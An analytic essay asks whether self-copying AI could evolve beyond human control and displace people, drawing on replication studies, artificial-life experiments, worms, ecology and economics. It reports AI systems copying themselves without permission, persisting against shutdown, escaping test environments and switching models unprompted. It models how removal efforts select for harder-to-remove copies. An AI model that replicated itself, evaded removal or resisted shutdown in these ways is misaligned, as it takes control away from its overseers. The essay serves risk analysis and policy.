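A reviewer can reject an AI system's plans for its successor, but has no such power over a copy that runs without permission on someone else's computer. If such copies could copy themselves, selection among them would continue without humans choosing which ones reproduce. Boudry thinks this will plausibly happen one day, by accident or through malice. He and the biologists therefore disagree mainly about how soon it might happen and how much harm it would do.

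*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy predicted that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay replies that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate with no human help and keep getting better at it. For undirected selection, that comes to five conditions:

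1. Systems copy themselves without permission.
2. Copies inherit the traits of the systems they came from.
3. Some of the differences between copies help them spread.
4. Copies obtain computing power, or the money to rent it.
5. Enough copies survive people's attempts to remove them.

### How far AI systems meet the conditions in 2026

Müller and colleagues point out that in controlled tests, AI systems have copied themselves to other computers, sometimes without being told to and sometimes without permission. Doing this outside tests is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, noted that agents still lost track of long tasks and that only certain laboratory studies had shown systems persisting despite attempts to shut them down. In October, Sourbut (2026) reported in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had broken out of their test environments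 and into other people's computers, but still classed full escape as hypothetical. In an earlier scenario, a "rogue replication" version of *AI 2027*, there were about 100,000 self-copying instances by November 2026.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated in October that small models might be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices if they keep improving at their past rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) quotes several objections, including one from software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication at all. Zhou and Freeman call their main result an upper bound on what would work in practice.

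Inheritance is the easiest condition to meet, because computers copy files exactly. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that sends its requests to a language model running elsewhere. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Even a megabyte of such files takes about a second to upload over a slow home connection, while the weights of a large model, at about a terabyte, would take more than nine days. But an agent copied without the weights stops working if the company that runs the model refuses to serve it. Copying the weights as well would remove that dependence but require far more hardware.

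Exact copying produces no variation, so useful changes have to come from somewhere else. Random changes break most software, much as they left von Neumann's automata unable to reproduce. Instructions written in ordinary language tolerate changes better, and the reworded prompts in Pilgrim's market experiment usually still worked. Agents also change themselves. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that an agent replaced the model it ran on although nobody had told it to. The biologists expect more of this. According to Open Forum, they argue that a language model could work out what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it. This would be much faster than random mutation, but nobody has shown such changes accumulating over generations outside a laboratory.

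Agents have tried to earn money by trading, doing gig work and issuing cryptocurrency. *Personality self-replicators* says that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, though hype makes the successes hard to judge. An agent's profits limit how fast it can multiply. If a copy costs $50 a month to run and earns $75, its $25 monthly profit pays for the first month of a new copy every two months. An agent that earns less than its running costs has to live on free services, stolen computing power or gifts. Gifts are plausible because some people want to see self-replicating agents at large and are working on them.

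The fifth condition was the furthest from being met early in 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the models could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

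To remove an agent, the hosting company can close its server, the model's provider can block its requests, or banks can stop its payments. Each of these is simple when one company is in charge and willing to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that where agents work across many organisations, nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. Copies of an agent could keep running unsupervised while their owner believes they are switched off.

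### A model of copying and removal

The last two conditions can be put into a simple model. Each copy makes b new copies a month, and in the same month people remove a fraction d of the existing ones. A population of N copies then becomes

N × (1 + b − d)

a month later, so it lasts only if b exceeds d.

If b is 0.5 and d is 0.6, the population shrinks by 10% a month. Even 10,000 copies would be down to a single one in a little over seven years. But suppose that ten of the 10,000 belong to a variant that is harder to find, so that people remove only 45% of it each month. That variant grows by 5% a month:

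| Months | Ordinary copies | Harder-to-remove copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 2,821 | 18 | 2,839 |
| 24 | 797 | 32 | 829 |
| 48 | 64 | 104 | 168 |
| 96 | 0 | 1,082 | 1,082 |
| 144 | 0 | 11,253 | 11,253 |

Removal works against the ordinary copies, so the total falls for about four years. Meanwhile the variant's share rises from 0.1% to more than half, although no copy has tried to become harder to remove. Anyone who counted only the total would miss this rise and think the removal was working.

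Antibiotics produce resistance in the same way. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research concludes that any imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help to escape it. In this model, removal raises the variant's share of the copies but not its numbers. Removal would also raise its numbers if the copies competed for the same computers, as bacteria compete for food.

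Resistance evolves only if copies inherit whatever protects them. If some copies survive because they happen to be on neglected machines, their descendants elsewhere will be as easy to remove as any others. Hiding may also make a copy reproduce more slowly. If hiding lowered b from 0.5 to 0.4, the variant in the table would shrink by 5% a month instead of growing.

The variant's slow early growth gives people time to respond. It needs about 12 years to grow from 10 copies to 10,000, and after five years it has fewer than 200. If people noticed it by then and raised its removal rate from 45% to 55%, it would begin to decline. It might also die out by chance. If copying and removal happen at random at the original rates, a lineage that begins with one copy has a 90% chance of dying out (0.45 divided by 0.5), and ten such lineages have a 35% chance of all dying out (0.9¹⁰). Early action is better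 because a large population gives rare variants many more chances to appear and spread.

But all this depends on the chosen numbers. A population growing 5% a month doubles every 14 months, whereas Zhou and Freeman expect doubling to take days. If copies doubled every five days, ten would become 10,000 in about 50 days, and people would have to remove about 15% of them every day to stop the growth.

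### Tierra and Avida

Biologists have watched selection happen in computers without a breeder since 1990, when the ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra. He wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself, and placed it in a block of memory. Errors occasionally changed an instruction. When the memory filled, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first. Ray did not score the programs or choose which ones reproduced.

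Shorter programs soon appeared, since they took less time to copy. One, a parasite with only 45 instructions, had no copying instructions of its own and used a neighbouring program's to reproduce. Parasites multiplied until they ran short of hosts, and then declined. Some hosts evolved immunity to the parasites. Hyperparasites followed, according to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* in The Brighter Side of News. When a parasite tried to use a hyperparasite's instructions, the hyperparasite took the parasite's processing time and used it to copy itself.

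Avida, a later system that Ofria and others worked on, produced similar contests. In experiments that Luis Zaman and colleagues published in 2014, a parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same logical operations. Hosts escaped by evolving different operations, and parasites then evolved to perform those too. Hosts with parasites evolved to perform more complex operations than hosts without them.

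In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complexity evolves. They gave programs extra processing time for performing logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, and not the simpler ones that could serve as steps towards it, it evolved in none of 50. The researchers chose the rewards, so the experiment was closer to breeding than Tierra was, but it suggests that undirected selection will not produce a complicated ability unless the steps leading to it are also advantageous.

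These experiments are good evidence that exploitation can arise without intelligence or intent wherever programs copy themselves and share resources, but they are poor evidence about how capable the exploiters would become. According to The NESS (2026), the blog of the New England Skeptical Society, such a simulation needs little more than code that competes, mutates and reproduces. Ray designed Tierra's language so that programs would often still work after a random change, and he wrote the first program so that it could already copy itself. An AI agent on the internet would have neither advantage by default. Tierra's programs mostly became shorter and faster, and one could copy itself with only 22 instructions. Nobody was trying to wipe them out, and they could not have run outside the virtual computer that Ray had built for them.

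### Four decades of worms and viruses

Computer viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves onto other people's machines, and they spread even though people try to stop them. They have done so since the early 1980s, often very quickly. In January 2003 the Slammer worm at first doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Such programs can also be hard to eradicate. An example given in *Personality self-replicators* is Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. Authorities from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

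Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to AI systems reproducing in the wild. A new virus may spread for a time, but defenders usually catch up long before it has infected every computer. He expects a similar arms race with escaped AI, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI systems help to hunt the escaped ones. Sourbut similarly considers ordinary cybercrime largely manageable, despite damage he puts at trillions of dollars a year, because defenders often find and repair weaknesses at least as early as attackers find them.

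This record is better evidence about whether people can remove self-copying programs than about how such programs would evolve through undirected selection. Some viruses rewrite their code each time they copy themselves, but the changes only disguise them. Human programmers have added the new abilities, so the arms race has been between people. An AI agent could make such changes itself. Slammer depended on a single flaw, and repairing that flaw protected a computer from it. Zhou and Freeman expect that an AI replicator could figure out unfamiliar devices by itself, in which case one repair would not stop it.

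AI is at a disadvantage in other respects. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, while a capable model is many millions of times larger and needs enough computing power that the machine's owner may notice. An escaped system would also begin with the traits its developers had selected. Boudry stresses that the coronavirus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI systems have been domesticated throughout their history. Müller and colleagues accept this difference, but they compared AI to the virus because people knew how such a virus could emerge and could have regulated those routes beforehand.

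Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey. One exception is a fungus that infects amphibians, which has contributed to the presumed extinction of about 90 species since the late twentieth century. It could do so partly because it had other hosts. Boudry mentions another exception, the large animals that humans wiped out in the last ice age, but replies that those animals had no comparable intelligence on their side, while people would have AI systems on theirs. His reply is reasonable as long as the defending systems are at least as capable as the ones they defend against and remain under control.

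### How complete control has to be

The biologists want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. They base this on the table, where resistant copies took over when the removal rate was high but not high enough.

But removal does not have to be perfect in the model, as long as d exceeds b for every variant that appears. Smallpox, which Boudry cites as the only infectious disease humans have eradicated, disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone, because each case led to fewer than one new case on average. Combining methods of removal also helps. If one copy in 10,000 can evade the first method and one in 10,000 can evade the second, and the two abilities are unrelated, only one in 100 million can evade both. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. The calculation is less reassuring for AI than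 for bacteria, because an agent that can plan might acquire both abilities in a single revision.

Absolute control is also impossible for models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy. It makes more sense as an aim before any population exists, because a long campaign against thousands of copies would leave survivors for selection to act on, and preventing the first unauthorised copies would not. Boudry agrees on this point and supports a ban on self-replicating agents. If prevention failed, the arms race he describes would be a more realistic prospect than absolute control, and a fast first response would matter more than a perfect one.

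### Thresholds for intervention

A ban on self-replication needs a way to tell when a system is too close to replicating itself. In July 2026 Rana and Singh objected that regulators would find it hard to apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. Their example is Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent refine its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such an agent already has a kind of heritable variation, regardless of how it scores on capability tests.

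Their proposed assessment of the whole system around a model covers much the same ground as the five conditions. They would make release depend on the following requirements:

- The system cannot obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant of an agent carries a digital signature, which the developer can revoke.
- Agents run in a closed environment, and an independent record shows their riskier uses of tools.
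- The system passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance, including in unfamiliar conditions.

Most of these are pass-or-fail rules, and Rana and Singh attach no numbers to them. A developer could use the copying model to set a numerical rule. It could start a known number of copies in a closed network, measure how fast they multiply and what share its security team finds in a month, and refuse to release the system unless the removal rate was well above the copying rate. The result would hold only for the variants tested, so the developer would have to repeat the test as agents changed.

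Thresholds also bind only the developers who apply them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says rogue replication is at the limit of what organisations that deploy agents can govern. *Personality self-replicators* therefore recommends that hosting companies, model providers and financial services plan how to detect and block such agents before any are at large, though it warns that distinguishing these agents from legitimate autonomous ones may be very difficult. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic advises making computers harder to infect but also preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

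## From being outcompeted to being displaced

Premise 4 holds that systems fitter than humans will displace them rather than live alongside them. Higher fitness is not enough to cause displacement. Some gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, while a human generation takes about 25 years, yet bacteria have not displaced humans, because the two mostly need different things. AI systems that spread faster than people would displace them only by taking what people need to live, or by removing others' reasons to provide it.

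### How humans and AI compare

Hendrycks expects AIs to become fitter than humans in every respect, often vastly so. Computer processors operate at least a million times faster than neurons. He calculates that at that ratio, an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think every second. A person can maintain 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI might maintain millions, so AIs could work together in much larger groups. Software can also be copied exactly and almost instantly, whereas people need nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise it, and the child inherits only half of each parent's genome.

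Most of this concerns ability, and only the point about copying directly concerns fitness. The speed figure is also misleading, because a language model performs billions of operations to produce one word. It may write a hundred times faster than a person types, but not a million times faster.

Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs over humans. When a company replaces a clerk with an AI system, the system spreads by taking the clerk's job. But losing the job doesn't kill him, and what happens to him next depends on what other means of support he has.

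In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, which share an ancestor with humans from millions of years ago and now depend on humans for their survival. People endangered gorillas by hunting them and clearing their forests, without needing to compete with them for food. But mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand because people protect them. The comparison therefore better supports the claim that humans would lose control than the claim that they would go extinct. It also leaves out an advantage that gorillas never had, which is that humans design the machines and can choose which ones to reproduce.

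### Competitive exclusion

In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes with the same bacteria for food. One species died out. When he paired the losing species with a third, which fed mainly on yeast at the bottom of the tube, both survived. Two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely in steady conditions, a general rule that ecologists call competitive exclusion.

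A standard model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s, shows when exclusion happens. Suppose an environment has room for 100 humans if there are no AIs, and for 1,000 AIs if there are no humans. With H humans and A AIs, the growth rates are

humans: r × (1 − (H + αA) / 100)

AIs: s × (1 − (A + βH) / 1,000)

Here r and s are the rates at which each population grows when it has plenty of room, α is the share of a human place that each AI takes up, and β is the number of AI places that each human takes up.

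A population stops changing when its bracket equals zero. If each AI takes up 0.05 of a human place and each human takes up 0.5 of an AI place, then

H = 100 − 0.05A and A = 1,000 − 0.5H,

which gives about 51 humans and 974 AIs. Both populations persist, although AIs outnumber humans by 19 to one. Other values of α give these results, with β still at 0.5:

| Human places each AI takes up | Humans | AIs |
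|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 950 |
| 0.02 | 81 | 960 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 974 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 995 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Humans survive if α is below 0.1, because a full population of 1,000 AIs then leaves them some room. At 0.2, the AIs would take up 200 places when only 100 exist, so the human population falls to zero.

The growth rates r and s do not affect the numbers in the table. If AIs copied themselves a thousand times faster, they would fill their places sooner, but the middle row would still have 51 humans. Hendrycks's strongest point, the speed of copying, therefore cannot establish premise 4 by itself.

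Humans could die out even if each AI took very little of what humans need. If new power stations and chip factories made room for 2,000 AIs instead of 1,000, an α of 0.05 would be enough to exclude humans.

The model also allows better outcomes for humans. If each AI created 0.05 of a human place, for example by improving harvests, the human population would rise to about 146. If each human kept out 20 AIs by defending their place, then even with α at 0.2, neither population could invade once the other was full. The population established first, in this case humans, would remain.

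### Land, energy and computing power

α depends on which resources AIs and humans both use. A hectare of wheat with an average yield provides enough calories for about 16 people. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place supplies about 100 kilowatts on average, enough to run dozens of large AI chips. The same hectare cannot fully do both, so AIs and humans are most likely to compete for land and energy. For land, α is currently close to zero because data centres and their power supplies occupy a tiny fraction of the world's farmland.

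The price of computing power matters to people because it determines how cheaply a machine can do their work. Farmers would also have to outbid data centres for land, since owners would rent their fields to whoever paid most, and no AI would have to seize them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such competition could make necessities unaffordable even while the economy grew richer. How much people could still buy would depend on their incomes, which for most people today come from wages.

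### Comparative advantage

The standard economic reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo explained in 1817. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people do. A highly skilled worker may be better than everyone else at every job, but cannot work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time. AIs would face the same constraint, so they would benefit from leaving some jobs to humans.

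Suppose that in one hour a person can mend one chair or write 10 letters, and an AI can mend 100 chairs or write 10,000 letters. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 100 letters for every chair it mends, while the person gives up only 10. Total output is higher if the person mends chairs and the AI writes letters.

Now suppose an hour of the AI's time costs $1. It can mend a chair for a cent, so nobody will pay a person more than a cent to mend one. A person who mends one chair an hour therefore earns a cent an hour, compared with a tenth of a cent for writing letters. Specialising in chairs makes him ten times better off, as Ricardo's principle predicts, but he earns only 12 cents in a 12-hour day and cannot buy a meal.

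Comparative advantage guarantees that trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on what they earn from it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that no law of economics ensures that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one or that those jobs will pay a decent wage.

### What would set wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In the long run, a worker in this economy earns at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. An hour's work could be worth a cent or $100, depending on how much computing power it takes to replace it and what else that computing power could do. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, because computing power would be valuable.

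But workers' share of income falls towards zero. If all human workers together can do as much as one unit of computing power, they earn half of all income when the economy has one unit. When it has 99 units, they earn 1%, though their wage is the same as before.

Restrepo also explains why humans and AIs would not simply divide the work between them, as Ricardo's best-known example might suggest. If only people supplied something essential, such as energy, its limited supply would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth using AI to supply it too. In the model, the only work left exclusively to people is work that growth does not depend on, perhaps including crafts or hospitality, and it stays with them because their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated", since computing power might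 be more useful for mastering fusion energy or defending the planet against asteroids.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They are much less confident than he is that workers would benefit. Restrepo's model leaves out scarce materials, space and energy. It also compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation. Their wages could fall on the way from partial to full automation, as wages have when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and his co-authors do expect the change to be slow in places, citing an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at some tasks that computer vision can already perform, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

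Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows what happens when land is included. It uses a common formula for an economy's output, which with illustrative exponents is

Y = A × L⁰·⁶ × K⁰·³ × W⁰·¹

where L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital such as factories, W is land and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more worker, which here is 0.6 × Y / L.

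If AI multiplies labour by 100 and nothing else changes, output rises about 16-fold and the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, output rises 63-fold and the wage falls by only 37%. This smaller fall comes entirely from the fixed supply of land, and a 58% improvement in technology would cancel it. Better technology could therefore keep wages rising for many years, but not forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

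Before the Industrial Revolution, wages rarely stayed below subsistence for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. If AIs can do all human work, wages can instead keep falling to the cost of the energy an AI needs, which may be far too little to feed a person. Similarly, in competitive exclusion, the species that can survive on the least of a shared resource eliminates the other.

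The article's guess is that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. It adds that this is a forecast about wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

### What happened to working horses

Working horses went through something similar. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%. Tractors worked faster, and a study in the South found that they cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. The decline also sped up, with numbers falling 44% from 1920 to 1940 and 57% from 1950 to 1958.

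Horses kept a comparative advantage for a while. A farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often could not afford a tractor, so in 1956 about a third of American farms still used horses or mules. But two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than 10 days that year, and even this work was disappearing as small farms merged. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1956, 49% became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

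Horses' work stopped being worth the cost of keeping them, and a person whose wage fell below the cost of living would be in the same position. But horses owned nothing, so when tractors made farms more productive, all the gains went to farmers, landowners and customers. People own the companies, land and machines that AI would make more productive, and many can vote to tax the profits and share them. People are also the customers for most of what the economy produces, whereas tractors were not built to serve horses.

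The comparison therefore fits a person without savings in a country without elections much better than it fits humanity as a whole. For everyone else, whether it fits depends on whether ownership and votes would still protect them once nobody needed human work.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people were needed to run them. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

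In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses supply what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because their work is useful. If AI did the work, ordinary people could lose that income, and businesses could stop producing for them.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gave governments a reason to educate their people and extend political rights, and it gave police officers and soldiers the power to refuse an order. The need is weaker in states funded by oil, where citizens who pay no tax may take less part in politics and the government can use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would need its people even less.

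Similarly, an ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them or lose to less harmful ones. If AI systems also spread ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without living believers.

This process could displace humans even if every AI system obeyed its owner, none sought power, and people kept complete control over which systems were copied. Selection would act instead on companies and states, because those that insist on keeping people in charge may lose to those that do not.

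Kulveit's team distinguishes between losing influence relative to AI and becoming unable to meet basic needs. People could lose relative influence while growing richer. Suppose AI systems control 1% of all spending, and the amount they control grows by 10% a year while the amount people control grows by 2%. After 61 years each controls half, and the amount people control has more than tripled. After 122 years people control only about 1%, but that is 11 times the amount they started with. They might not notice any loss until they needed something in fixed supply, such as land, and found that AI systems could easily outbid them.

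Attempts to help can also shift the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, but the government no longer depends on them.

### Owners, voters and resistance

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that somebody will still own the machines. An AI does not earn money for itself unless the law lets it own property, so income that no longer goes to workers would go to the human owners of capital. Competition would not force those owners to give up their property, since they could let AIs run their businesses without any supervision and keep the profits. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%.

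On this view, the danger is that a small number of owners and officials would hold nearly all the power. The essay argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies could lose their positions if their AI systems advised them honestly. The systems would warn them in time, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement. The essay estimates that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend. It also argues that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

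If this is right, gradual disempowerment would take influence away from most people without displacing humanity, since some humans would still be in charge. Thompson's team warns that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, in which case voting might not be enough to make them share.

The objection is weaker where it assumes that owners control what they own. Many workers own shares through their pension funds, but they rarely know which companies they own, let alone influence how those companies are run. Owners who could not follow what their AI systems were doing might similarly lack control, on a larger scale. Owners also depend on courts and police to protect their property, so they too would need the state to keep respecting their rights after it no longer needed their work.

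Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance a society would put up as it slid towards disaster. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He adds that people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

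Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less smooth path, but resistance can fail, and its chances depend partly on timing. Workers who threaten to strike have leverage only while their employer needs them, and protesters only while soldiers might refuse to fire on them. Both kinds of leverage exist now but would weaken as AI replaced workers and soldiers, so opposition that waited until the losses were obvious might come too late.

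### Humans and AI as one individual

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI might evolve into a single individual instead of competing. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises the idea. They compare this to the origin of complex cells, when one microbe began living inside another and the two eventually reproduced as one. In this merger, people might supply reproduction and energy, while AI handled information.

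For this to happen, Lewontin's conditions would have to hold for human-AI pairs, so pairs would have to produce new pairs that inherited their traits. Using a tool every day is not enough. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that society could create these conditions from outside. For example, it could require everyone to carry an AI device, and could give each child a device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. Selection would then favour families whose humans and AIs worked well together, and the two would become more dependent on each other.

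An experiment in the same paper shows how selection on pairs can prevent competitive exclusion. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell grew 60 small communities of bacteria, each with equal numbers of two strains that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Every two days they discarded half the communities and used each of the rest to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had replaced the red one in every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities whose mixed colour was closest to yellow, meaning a nearly equal mixture, both strains survived. The red strain survived because each community's success depended on having both strains, not because it had become a better competitor.

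Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes that human–AI evolution might take:

- AI systems that persist and change without reproducing could influence which people have children. This would alter human evolution but would not create a new individual.
- AI systems that reproduce independently could form partnerships with humans, as separate species do in nature. Their interests could also diverge, so the partnership would need ways to punish or exclude cheats.
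- Parents could pass AI systems on to their children, so that each family's humans and AI formed one line of descent. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual.

The inherited route is a long way off. A child's AI would have to resemble the parents' AI more than other people's, but vast numbers of people now use the same few models. Companies also replace those models within months or years, so little of what parents used would remain by the time their children grew up. Saved conversations and settings could provide some inheritance if families kept them.

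Companies might reach that point sooner. Rainey notes that businesses do not normally have offspring. But if a company's routines and decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. The copy would resemble its parent, and selection could act on whole businesses. These businesses would probably keep the people who complied best with the AI's routines.

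Merging would therefore not guarantee humans an equal place. One of the partners that formed complex cells gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried and says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". Mitochondria have lasted, but humans in that position would have survived by losing control.

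### Extinction

Killing every human would be much harder than taking away their influence. A three-person team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. Vermeer reported in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that the team initially hypothesised that no scenario would show AI to be a definite extinction threat, because humans are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

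The team concluded that the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, because they could not hit everyone, contaminate all usable farmland or produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone.

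Competitive exclusion would not require an attack, and it would be much slower than one. Suppose the 100 humans in the earlier model stand for today's eight billion people, and that the population could grow by at most 2% a year with plenty of room. If there were 1,000 AIs, each taking up 0.2 of a human place, the population would take nearly 700 years to fall to 5,000. Humanity's numbers and wide spread would not prevent this, because the same shortage would reach people everywhere. But people would have centuries to reclaim land and energy, provided they still had enough influence to do so.

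## Whether selection prevails in the long run

People might have centuries to respond to a slow decline, but stars will shine for billions of years. Over that time, the argument goes, any lasting difference in growth, however small, decides the outcome. Suppose humans keep control for a thousand years and nearly all AI systems serve them well. If a few systems put their own growth first and so grow even slightly faster, they will eventually hold almost everything. On this argument, every defence only delays the outcome, which supports premise 5, that nothing will stop the process for good.

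### How small advantages add up

Take two groups of equal size. One stays the same size, while the other grows by 0.1% a year, an advantage of 0.1 percentage points. After a century the second group is only about 10% larger. After 10,000 years it is larger by a factor of

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000.

Starting small makes little difference. A group that begins at a millionth of its rival's size catches up in about 14,000 years. A smaller advantage doesn't save the slower group either, because an advantage a tenth as large simply takes ten times as long:

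| Advantage per year | Years for the faster group to go from half of the total to 99% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 460 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 46,000 |
| 0.001% | 460,000 |

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the advantage lasts. If a coin toss decided each year which group grew by the extra 0.1%, their sizes would typically differ by about 10% after 10,000 years. The advantage also has to persist as the group that has it grows, whereas Tierra's parasites lost theirs as they multiplied.

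### From growth to a frontier

Growth also needs room. The world uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that rose by 1% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years, and the output of 100 billion such stars, roughly a galaxy's worth, about 2,500 years later. But our galaxy is around 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light, so nobody could have reached more than a small part of it by then.

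From that point on, the speed of expansion limits growth. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. After t years its growth rate is 3/t a year, which is 0.03% after 10,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. No group can keep an advantage of 0.1% a year when the whole civilisation is growing more slowly than that, so success depends instead on reaching the next star first.

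The economist Robin Hanson modelled this race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists launch "seeds", ships that each try to reach an "oasis" such as a star. Many seeds are lost on the way. The first to land at an oasis keeps it and founds a colony, which grows and then launches its own seeds.

Suppose a colony's resources double every ten years, so that after 100 years it can launch 1,000 seeds. If one in 500 survives the ten light-years to the next star, the colony founds two new ones. A colony that launches after 90 years can send only 500 seeds and founds one. But the trip takes 20 years at half the speed of light, so a lineage that launches after 90 years advances ten light-years every 110 years, while one that waits 100 years takes 120. The faster lineage therefore settles each star before the slower one arrives.

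Colonists at the frontier with more than one surviving seed can therefore trade the surplus for speed. Hanson concludes that this continues until only one seed per colony survives on average, and that the colonists who remain in front mainly value "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences would hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilisations.

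Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies act independently, and that nobody can enforce ownership of empty stars. He defended the last assumption in a March 1998 email, explaining that the resources needed to catch a ship that has slipped ahead grow roughly exponentially with its lead. His model leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences, which he thought might be its most serious omission.

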